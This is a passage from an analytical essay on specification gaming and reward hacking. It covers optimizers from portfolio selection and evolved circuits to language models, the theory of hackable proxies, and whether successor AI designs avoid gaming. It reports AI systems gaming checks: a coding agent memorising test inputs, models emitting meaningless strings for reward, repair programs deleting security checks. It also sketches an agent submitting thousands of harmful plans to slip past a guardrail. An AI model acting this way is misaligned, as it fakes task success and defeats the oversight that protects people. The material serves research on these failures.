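Here e is chance error, which shrinks as the number of observations n grows, and b is error that stays the same regardless of n. An optimizer that picks designs with a lucky e is overfitting, and one that picks designs with a large b is gaming. The practical test is whether more observations of the same kind would remove the failure.

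### Portfolios and checkerboards

Mean-variance optimization is a standard method for choosing investments. It uses estimates of each asset's return and risk, and of how the assets move together, to calculate the mix with the best trade-off between risk and return. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989), Michaud argued that the method tends to maximize the effects of errors in these estimates, and that without constraints it can do worse than putting equal amounts into each asset.

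If 100 funds all have a true expected return of 5 percent a year, and their yearly results vary by 20 percentage points, a 25-year average has a typical error of 20/√25, or 4 points. The highest of 100 independent averages will be about 2.5 typical errors above the truth, at 15 percent. An optimizer that maximizes estimated return would put the money in that fund, for an expected return of 5 percent and more risk than an equal split. This is overfitting, because the overestimate shrinks with more data. With 100 years of data, the best fund would appear to return only 10 percent.

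In 2006, Mark Kritzman dismissed the charge of "error maximization" in portfolio optimization as hype. Michaud (2019), in a *Comment on* Kritzman's paper, replied that the paper consisted of two examples. Michaud had never rejected portfolio optimization altogether, and thought that carefully adjusting the inputs could make it more useful.

Structural engineering has a clearer case of gaming. In topology optimization, an algorithm optimizes where to place a limited amount of material so that a structure bends as little as possible under a load. It divides the area into small squares and calculates the bending with a finite-element model, which computes movement at the corners of the squares and interpolates the rest. Two solid squares that touch only at a corner would pivot there when built. The model joins them at that corner, but its simple interpolation can't represent the sharp bending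 around it, so the model overstates their stiffness. An optimizer that maximizes stiffness may therefore fill whole regions with a checkerboard of solid and empty squares.

Alejandro Díaz and Ole Sigmund showed in 1995 that this artificial stiffness can explain the checkerboard pattern. A finer grid of the same squares produces a finer checkerboard, so the failure counts as gaming under the test above.

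Checkerboards also appeared under four optimizers, according to reports from 1988 to 1996 listed in *Topology optimizations of structures with inverse Fourier transform and real coded* (Sawada, 2015). Two of them, homogenization and SIMP, gradually adjust the density of the material in each square. The third is a genetic algorithm. The fourth, evolutionary structural optimization, removes the material that contributes least and, despite its name, does not use breeding.

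This is better evidence for universality than most pairs of anecdotes, because quite different searches exploited the same known flaw. Sims's creatures and OpenAI's hide-and-seek players also exploited simulators that cut physics into small pieces, but the engineers wrote their simulators for their own purposes. Sawada's list doesn't include how often each method produced checkerboards, so it can't show that the four were equally prone to them.

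### Repairs that delete the feature

GenProg, the evolutionary program that once deleted its answer files, is already part of the AI record, but software engineers have also counted its successes and failures. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined a benchmark of 105 defects, 55 of which GenProg's developers had reported fixing, and found correct repairs for only two.

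Some of the errors came from what Qi and colleagues call weak proxies. Several test scripts checked only that a program ended with exit code 0, which usually signals success, and ignored its output. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches gave correct outputs even on the test inputs.

GenProg produced 110 patches that gave correct outputs on those inputs, but 104 of them amounted to deleting part of the program. If a function crashes during a test, removing it stops the crash, and the patch passes as long as no other test needs what the function did. Some of these patches removed security checks. Software engineers could reasonably call these deletions overfitting, since more tests would catch them. Patches that only had to produce the right exit code are gaming, because they would still pass if more tests of the exit code were added.

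The benchmark is also a problem for the universality hypothesis, which attributes gaming to *strong* optimization. Another system, RSRepair, tried patches at random, and 37 of its 44 passing patches were also deletions. GenProg's evolutionary search was probably little better than random here, because most defects came with a single failing test. A candidate either passed that test or scored no better than the broken program, which left no partial progress to select for. Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, which can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18.

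Weak search was enough because it could reach deletions much more easily than real repairs. Another repair system could in principle reach correct patches for 20 of the defects, but only three of those patches lay within GenProg's search space. When Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches, correct or incorrect.

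### Eurisko and the evolved radio

Eurisko, the program in which a rule was credited with other rules' discoveries, had no neural network. Douglas Lenat built it from explicit rules and concepts, each stored as a record with labelled slots. One slot held the item's Worth, a number up to about 1,000, and another could name its creator. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains that the program could write new rules, and that one of these, H59, soon reached a Worth of nearly 999.

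Lenat was excited at first and couldn't see what made the rule so good. Whenever another rule produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. More conjectures would only have given it more credit, so this was gaming. It was hard to stop because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not change it.

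H59 arose without physics simulators, deep learning or the AI safety community. It isn't entirely independent of evolutionary search, since Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, compares Eurisko's method to genetic evolution because it altered and combined ideas and kept those that rated well. People who worry about AI also helped make the story famous later, including those who retell it on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is a common topic.

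The circuit that became a radio receiver is even less separate from the evolutionary anecdotes, because an evolutionary algorithm designed it and the 2026 anecdote collection includes it. But the experiment ran on real transistors, so a simulator bug can't explain the result, and the report gives the number of successful runs. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator from ten transistors. Layzell first rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation, but random circuits almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to select. He then rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, much as NetHack designers reward the running score.

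Some circuits exploited this by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough to score well during each test, which lasted about two milliseconds. Yet the same optimizer, with the same imperfect proxy, gave the designers what they wanted at least half the time. Of the 20 runs, 10 ended with a real oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency.

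Some of the working oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. This is a different problem, closer to overfitting, because tests under more varied conditions would have exposed it.

| Case | Optimizer | Failure | Overlap with the AI record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolios | Formula for risk and return | Overfitting | Very little |
| Checkerboards | Four methods, one of them genetic | Gaming | Simplified physics |
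| Program repair | Genetic and random search | Both | GenProg is already in it |
| Eurisko | Rules that write rules | Gaming | Resembles evolution; retold by the same community |
| Evolved radio | Genetic algorithm on hardware | Mostly gaming | Already in it |

Only the portfolios and the checkerboards come entirely from outside computing research, and of these two, only the checkerboards are clearly gaming. Other fields therefore add one good independent case, the checkerboards, and one partly independent case, Eurisko. These are useful because the record has so few independent observations, but they add much less than a list of five fields suggests.

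### Whether a broad definition makes recurrence cheap

A sceptic could object that gaming recurs everywhere because people define it so broadly. Rogero's examples of reward hacking, for instance, include the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals. If every gap between a score and its purpose counts, the 100 funds count too, and their gap follows from arithmetic, because the highest of many noisy scores will, on average, overstate the quality of the design it belongs to. Such gaps would appear under every optimizer whether or not the universality hypothesis were true in any interesting sense, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.

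Dharna and colleagues' collection attributes exploits and breakthroughs to the same optimization process, and groups AlphaGo's famous move with the boat that drove in circles. That process may well produce both, but if a brilliant solution and a cheat are both examples of the same tendency, no outcome could be evidence against it.

The best reply is to use a stricter definition and see which cases remain. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) proposes a clear warning sign of gaming, which is a score that rises from one stage of optimization to the next while an independent measure of the task falls. Wahi also shows why an inaccurate score isn't enough for gaming. If a judge gives every answer ten points too many, every score is wrong, but the highest-scoring answer is still the best one.

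Requiring the independent measure to fall would be too strict, as Wahi acknowledges. In one of Wahi's examples, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying the vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. A workable definition would require that the score rises, that the independent measure doesn't improve, and that more data of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem. Checkerboards, H59 and the falling creatures qualify, but the funds don't. The pneumonia network is a borderline case, because more scans from the same hospitals would have left its shortcut intact, but scans from other hospitals exposed it.

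So gaming still recurs across optimizers if we accept the objection, though in fewer cases. The stricter definition also helps the sceptic, because it allows a well-run experiment to find that an optimizer did not game its objective.

### An optimizer that gamed less

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report such a result. They tuned a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to give shorter answers, using both GRPO and evolution strategies. The reward depended only on length:

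$$R=-\bigl|\operatorname{len}(\text{answer})-\operatorname{len}(\text{shortest correct answer})\bigr|$$

The reward depended only on the answer's length, so if the shortest correct answer was "Red", any three characters earned the full reward. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model prevented. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without gaming, even though they had no such penalty.

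In each round, Qiu and colleagues' method makes 30 copies of the model, adds small random changes to all the weights of each copy, scores the copies, and shifts the model's weights towards the changes that scored well. They suggest that this favours solutions that still score well when the weights change slightly, so an exploit that works only with exact weights gains little. They also suggest that GRPO has more chances to find a token that games the reward, because it makes random choices one token at a time. They present both explanations as hypotheses that still need direct evidence.

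A simple example shows how the argument works. Suppose honest answers earn 0.9 under almost any small change to the weights. An exploit earns 1.0 in a share q of the altered copies and 0.2 in the rest. Its average beats the honest one only if

$$1.0\,q+0.2\,(1-q)>0.9$$

so the exploit has to survive in more than 87.5 percent of the copies. If this is what protected the model, evolution strategies should still take exploits that are robust to small changes. They seem to. Ha's algorithm adjusted its walkers by nearly the same rule, and without limits on body size it produced the "Bloopers". A tall walker that falls forward will still fall forward if its legs are slightly longer or shorter.

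The main comparison covers two settings for evolution strategies, with four runs each. If the eight runs were independent and the true rate of gaming per run were 50 percent, the chance that none would game the reward would be 0.4 percent. If the true rate were 10 percent, it would be 43 percent. The result is therefore about 110 times as likely at the lower rate, but this evidence covers only one model and one easily gamed reward.

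Follow-up work has focused on other effects. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) notes that Qiu and colleagues relied mostly on a single dataset and did not thoroughly analyse how the model deteriorates with continued training. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained with evolution strategies can still reach a wider range of correct solutions than models trained with GRPO. This fits the idea that GRPO concentrates on fewer answers, but the study compared correct solutions rather than exploits.

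A different kind of evolutionary search found loopholes readily. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes. They rewarded a language model for good outcomes under these rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. With the same number of attempts, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61 percent of the known loopholes and an evolutionary search over prompts rediscovered 53 percent. Sampling many plans from the unchanged model found 54 percent. The prompt search didn't change the model's weights, so its result doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues, but it shows that "evolution games less" is too broad a conclusion.

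### Why stronger models sometimes game less

If optimization causes gaming, we might expect more capable systems to game more, but the 2026 findings that Rogero collects are mixed. Cursor found that more capable models generally reward hacked more, except among GPT models. The same was true on a test called ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models generally reward hacked less.

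In SpecBench, coding agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The benchmark measures gaming as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but the stronger models had smaller gaps. One agent clearly gamed the tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. Other gaps came from features that worked alone but failed together, which may just be poor engineering. The same gap is also the usual measure of overfitting, so the stronger models' smaller gaps probably reflect, in part, greater skill rather than less gaming.

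ImpossibleBench removes this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. The difference between the two designs may explain much of the disagreement. Let s be the chance that a model can solve a task honestly, and e the chance that it finds and uses an exploit when it can't. The rate of gaming is then

$$(1-s)\,e$$

Greater capability raises s, which reduces gaming, but it can also raise e. The figures below are invented.

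| Model | s | e | Gaming on ordinary tasks | Gaming on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Strong | 90% | 90% | 9% | 90% |

On ordinary tasks, gaming rises and then falls as models improve, while on impossible tasks it keeps rising. This account fits Thaman's finding that models which don't game standard tasks may game harder versions. It also fits GenProg, which deleted features when it couldn't find a repair. The formula doesn't explain the exceptions for GPT and Claude models, which may come from differences in how companies train them.

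SpecBench also varied the search procedure that decides which draft an agent should improve next. Codex had its largest gap with a procedure that always keeps the best draft so far, and OpenCode had its largest with one that explores several branches. No procedure produced the smallest gap for every agent.

### When the checker is exact

The quality of the checker may matter more than any of this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with GRPO against a checker that accepted some wrong answers. During training, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions. The model had already learned to produce both right answers and exploits before this stage, so the experiment shows how training amplifies an exploit but doesn't show how a model discovers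 one.

Formal mathematics leaves almost no room for specification gaming. In a proof language such as Lean, a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. Unless that program has a bug or extra assumptions are added to the proof, a model can't get an invalid argument accepted, however long it searches. If the goal is to prove a given formal statement, passing the check is practically the same as achieving the goal.

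A formal statement can still differ from what its writer meant. Under Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone leaves out the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A system asked to settle it could return a valid one-line disproof that has no bearing on the actual theorem. Similarly, if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so even a valid proof is worthless. People still have to read the statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

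The universality hypothesis concerns imperfect proxies, so results with exact checkers don't refute it. They do rule out a careless version in which optimization produces gaming regardless of the proxy. The other contrary results similarly cast doubt on the phrase "whatever the optimizer". If the hypothesis is compatible both with GRPO gaming a reward and with evolution strategies not gaming it, and predicts neither, then neither result can support it.

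To be worth testing, a version of the universality hypothesis has to predict where gaming will be common and where it will be rare. On the evidence here, gaming should become rarer as the checker improves and as honest solutions become easier to find, and more common as exploits become easier to reach. Evolution strategies should avoid fragile exploits but not robust ones. Researchers could test this last prediction by giving GRPO and evolution strategies two loopholes that earn the same reward, only one of which still works after small changes to the model's weights. If evolution strategies avoided both, Qiu and colleagues' explanation would be wrong, and the choice of optimizer would matter more than the universality hypothesis predicts.

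## When theory predicts gaming, and which successor designs meet the conditions

A mathematical result that doesn't depend on the optimizer would apply to a successor paradigm as much as to deep learning. Researchers have proved several such results, usually by working out what can happen to a true objective as a proxy for it rises. Each result covers a successor only if its assumptions about the proxy, the world and the thoroughness of the search hold for that successor.

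### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For two policies π and π′, that means

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where J is the total reward a policy earns on average. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

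Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. The robot can raise its score only by cleaning more of the rewarded rooms, which adds at least as much value as the owner loses if it skips the kitchen. If the owner rewards cleaning only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

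The safe version stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The first averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. The second averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the first robot scores higher on the proxy even though it is worse.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a hackable proxy is almost unavoidable. If the available policies include a small region in which every probability can vary freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward has a direction of steepest increase. Unless the proxy and the true reward share that direction, some small change in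 policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, but nothing about the optimizer. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered, because they include such a region too.

If the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected.

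Skalse and colleagues write, however, that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". When the cleaning robot maximises its reward for the attic and bedroom, it cleans both, which is worth at least 2 points to its owner and beats cleaning the kitchen alone. Fully maximising the proxy therefore leads to a better outcome, even though the proxy misranks a pair of policies. The paper's definition of hackability also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which a search is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and found hacking in five.

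### When an omission does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a stronger conclusion by making stronger assumptions. It models a robot whose objective includes only some of the things its owner values. Resources are limited, so improving one thing eventually means giving up another.

In their example, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

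| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility first rises, then falls below its starting value, while the proxy rises throughout. The loss stops at 14.1 here because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a neglected attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level.

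Their theorem also requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when each extra unit of something adds less value or takes more resources to produce. If the website's limit applied to the plain sum of the four attributes, moving a unit from well-being to revenue would leave the designers' utility unchanged.

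They note that the result holds regardless of the robot's optimization algorithm, but their model assumes that the robot eventually maximizes the proxy. The theorem therefore covers any optimizer that does so, but it doesn't establish which optimizers do.

The omission doesn't have to be large. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of what it calls severe misalignment, in which reaching a goal pays a large reward M but commits the agent to a long wait before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it also pays M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate stage. If the wait lasts 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about M/1,000 per step, so an agent that stays at the intermediate stage earns about fifty times as much. Similarly, the CoastRunners boat circled for points instead of finishing the race.

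Other results that describe gaming as inevitable concern a much smaller loss. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves that any optimized agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation doesn't measure, assuming its effort is limited and responds to the evaluation. Suppose an agent splits 100 units of effort between two equally important qualities, one measured and one unmeasured, and each is worth the square root of the effort put into it. The total is worth at most 14.1, when the split is even. If the agent gives the unmeasured quality half its proper weight, it puts 80 units into the measured quality and 20 into the other, and the total is worth 13.4.

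That is 5 percent worse than the ideal, and most people would still be glad of the agent's help. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that much of the theory shows only that an agent falls short of the best outcome, which need not be harmful. They call an outcome detrimental if it is worse than deploying no agent. To judge whether an outcome is catastrophic, they compare it with a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world without the improvements people have made. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but the result is still far better than such a world.

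Wang and Huang's other main result is more worrying, because it shows that evaluators can end up checking a smaller share of an agent's behavior as it gains tools. If an agent has T tools and each pair can interact in its own way, there are T + T(T−1)/2 things to check. With one check per tool, evaluators cover 10 of 55 things for an agent with 10 tools, but only 100 of 5,050 for an agent with 100. The calculation depends on how many pairs interact and how much evaluators can check at once, but not on how the agent was built.

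### When extreme scores come from extreme errors

Harder optimization can keep producing better results even when the proxy is imperfect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the score as true quality V plus an error X, and find that the result depends heavily on how common extreme errors are. An error is *light-tailed* if large values quickly become very rare, as under a bell curve, and *heavy-tailed* if they become rare more slowly.

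Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is independent of it with a standard deviation of 1.73. For the heavy-tailed error, we can use Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which also has a standard deviation of 1.73.

| Score | Expected quality, light-tailed error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
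| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

If the error is light-tailed, a higher score still indicates higher quality, although the score overstates the quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, a score of 100 almost certainly comes from an extreme error, and the winner is about as good as a random candidate. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, both patterns hold in the limit for anything that selects high scorers. The calculation uses only the selection, so an evolutionary algorithm would face the same problem as a language model choosing among its own drafts.

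Language-model developers often try to limit gaming by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour, usually measured by KL divergence. This penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If a model learns to give an answer overrated by 10,000 points once in every thousand responses, its average reward rises by about 10 while its behaviour barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no measured change.

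Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, partly by scoring tens of thousands of sequences of text, and the results were consistent with light tails. That is reassuring only if the error is independent of quality, which they doubt. Other researchers have found that optimizing against reward models eventually lowers quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains this. Dependence can prevent optimization from selecting better candidates even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, only middling candidates have any error, and raising the required score just selects middling candidates whose errors happen to raise their scores.

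### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader account of reward hacking that covers many of these cases but proves less. Its Proxy Compression Hypothesis attributes reward hacking to three interacting forces: compression, amplification and co-adaptation. In compression, an evaluator reduces many qualities to a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same mark. In amplification, optimization favours whichever behaviour earns the mark most easily. In co-adaptation, developers revise the evaluator and the model adjusts in turn, which may preserve blind spots that the evaluator and the model share.

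Wang and colleagues at one point describe reward hacking as inevitable under these conditions, but the hypothesis is a way of organising findings and isn't backed by a theorem. Wahi points out that compression alone doesn't prove that hacking must occur, because a single number can contain all the information needed to rank answers to a particular task. The evidence also comes mostly from large neural networks. Compression and amplification could easily occur in other systems, but co-adaptation needs an evaluator that changes along with the system it judges. There was no such evaluator when Sims's falling creatures exploited a fixed measure of speed.

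### Four conditions for gaming

These results, together with the recorded cases, suggest four conditions that gaming needs.

- **An optimized objective.** Something favours behaviour according to a score.
- **A gap.** The score ranks some possible behaviour above another that the designers would prefer.
- **Sufficient search.** The optimizer can find behaviour that exploits the gap.
- **Freedom to act.** The system, or someone following its output, can carry that behaviour out.

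Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that the gap is nearly universal, but it doesn't cover whether an optimizer will find a way to exploit it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimizer searches well enough and can freely reallocate resources, then work out how much damage the gap does. The previous section's results fit this distinction between the gap and the search, since an exact proof checker can remove the gap, and evolution strategies may have trouble finding fragile exploits even where a gap exists.

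How much search a method needs to find an exploit depends on how far the exploit is from the starting point. Wahi distinguishes the behaviour a method could represent from the behaviour its search finds, and notes that a small change can be enough if the exploit is close by. GenProg and its random-search rival both found deletions because these were close to where the search started.

Freedom to act comes in degrees, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, show how much protection a limit on it can give. They start from a trusted reference policy and a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r on the situations that this policy meets. Following an earlier definition, they count a new policy as hacking if its true reward is lower than the reference policy's. The new policy's improvement in true reward is at least

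$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D-g^2}$$

where g is its gain on the proxy and D measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Rewards are in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and a gain of 1, a departure of 2 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.2. If the departure is 5, the bound falls to −0.4, so the new policy may be worse than the old one. If the new policy does something the reference policy never does, there is no guarantee at all.

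Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise find that gaming need not be harmful if the robot leaves alone the attributes its objective omits, or if people can update the objective before the robot has changed the world very much. Both remedies take away some of the freedom that would make a powerful system useful.

Even when all four conditions hold, gaming is not certain, because an intended solution may score as well as the exploit, or the search may find such a solution first and stay there. But if one condition clearly fails, past cases are poor evidence that the system will game its objective.

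### Which successors are really successors

Proposed alternatives to today's AI differ in which of these conditions they might avoid, and several would still use neural networks for part of the work.

| Design | Neural networks | Condition it might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale evolutionary search | Optional | None |
| Symbolic program synthesis | Often guide the search | The gap, if the specification is complete |
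| Planning with hand-written costs | Learn the world model | The gap, if the costs are right |
| Brain-like systems with innate rewards | Optional | The gap, if the rewards are right |
| Scientist AI | Estimate the probabilities | Freedom to act |
| Search without a fixed objective | Optional | The optimized objective |

The versions that use deep learning are only partly successors, and explanations of gaming based on neural networks could still apply to them.

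### Evolution and program synthesis

In a 2019 proposal for AI-generating algorithms, Jeff Clune suggested letting a search process design an AI's architecture, learning method and training tasks. He was encouraged that evolution had already produced human intelligence. His argument was mainly about how to reach general intelligence, and it gives no particular reason to expect less gaming. The search could produce neural networks, which would make the result only partly a successor, or it could produce programs or circuits that don't use neural networks.

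Qiu and colleagues' result with evolution strategies is the main reason to hope for less gaming, but under their explanation for it, sturdy exploits such as falling over would remain. Large-scale evolution with a fixed fitness function therefore meets all four conditions unless its designers find a way to remove one.

Program synthesis searches for a program that satisfies a specification, which may be a set of examples or a precise logical statement. People can read the finished program and sometimes prove that it meets the specification, which is an advantage over a network with billions of weights. Being able to read the program also makes some kinds of gaming easy to spot, such as storing a list of the expected answers.

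The search has no access to what the specification's author meant beyond the specification itself. If someone wants a sorting program and supplies only one example, in which 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3, a search that prefers short programs will probably return one that prints 1, 2, 3 whatever the input. More examples would fix this, so it is closer to overfitting than to gaming. GenProg's empty list is a clearer case of gaming, because it would still have passed if there had been more tests that checked only the order of the output. A complete logical specification removes the gap between what is specified and what is meant, but writing one for running a hospital would be much harder than writing one for sorting.

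Many current approaches are also hybrids. François Chollet, who co-founded Ndea in 2025 to work on program synthesis, wants deep learning to guide the search towards promising programs. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which are also hybrids, have both gamed their objectives in ways their users didn't want.

### Planning with hand-written costs

Yann LeCun proposed a design for autonomous AI in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A world model predicts the results of actions, a cost module scores those predictions, and the system searches for a sequence of actions with a low cost. Part of the cost module is hard-wired, so learning can't alter it, and engineers could use that part to limit the system's behaviour. LeCun has argued that such a system would be easier to control than a language model, because it would have to satisfy its objectives and guardrails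 each time it planned.

This is a good reason to expect the system to follow its written costs, but gaming comes from what those costs leave out. A planner that minimises a hand-written cost is optimizing a proxy, and making the cost impossible to alter also preserves its mistakes. Engineers could add a guardrail for each harm they foresee, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns what the cost still omits.

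Planning also adds a source of error, because the world model may predict a low cost for a plan that would go badly, even if the cost function is exactly right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Skalse and colleagues' definition to this problem, calling a model exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of two policies. Every useful world model is exploitable over a region of freely varying policies unless it ranks all of them correctly. The paper mentions LeCun's favoured predictive models as one of the methods concerned, but its proofs cover only finite sets of situations and actions.

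The practical danger depends on how far ahead the system plans. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next situation, and let ε be the size of reversal that the designers will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. No larger reversal can occur if the planning horizon, in steps, is at most

$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

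With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 1 percent, the safe horizon is 11 steps. To plan 101 steps ahead, the designers would need to cut the error to 0.01 percent. Beyond the safe horizon, a serious mistake is possible but not certain, because the formula describes the worst case.

Some of these failures would be overfitting, because more observations would improve the model. Others would persist if the model left out something that could not be learned from the observations. Either way, Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller is an early example of the problem. LeCun's world model would also be a neural network, so his design is only partly a successor.

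### Brain-like systems with innate rewards

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into two parts in his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. One part, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything from experience. The other, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives such as hunger, pain and some social instincts. In a future AI with this design, programmers would write the equivalent of the innate drives, and the system would learn how to satisfy them. The programmers could build the learning part from artificial neural networks, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on that choice.

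Byrnes thinks most reward functions people might write would give such a system little concern for human welfare, and he regards the choice of reward as an unsolved technical problem. He hopes researchers can work out how innate drives give rise to compassion and other social feelings in people, then use something similar in an AI. If they succeeded, the system might avoid an exploit because it cared about the people the exploit would harm.

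Humans are evidence for both the hope and the worry. Many people care about others even when nobody is watching. But people also eat sweeteners, which satisfy a taste for sugar without supplying the energy that made the taste useful. This isn't strictly specification gaming, because evolution had no intentions to violate, but an AI with a designer could fail in the same way. Copying human drives into an AI would also copy our ways of getting around them, and the AI might have many more options than we do.

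### Scientist AI

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that predicts without pursuing goals in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. The system is Bayesian, so it weighs each theory by its prior plausibility and by how well it predicts the data. It keeps several theories when the evidence doesn't clearly favor one.

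Bengio's group expects less gaming because the system has no goals for what happens after it answers. The ideal solution to its training problem is a set of correct probabilities, so more computing power should make its answers more accurate, whereas more power applied to an imperfect reward can make the result worse. An honest predictor would also have no reason to prefer answers that please its users or protect it from being switched off.

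This design addresses the conditions for gaming more directly than the other designs do, but it still relies on optimization. Neural networks would have to approximate the Bayesian calculation, and training would adjust them to reduce a measurable error. If that measure is flawed, training could favor networks that score well but approximate the calculation poorly. A predictor could also appear accurate because people act on its answers and make them come true, unless its training rules this out.

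A system designed without freedom to act can regain it through the people or programs that use it. For example, the group proposes using the system as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful plans. An agent that submits one harmful plan will almost certainly fail, but an agent that can submit 10,000 will probably get at least one through if the guardrail's mistakes are independent. The agent's search turns the guardrail's estimate into a proxy that can be gamed, even though the guardrail has no goal of its own. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as would treating repeated near misses as a warning.

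### Search without a fixed objective

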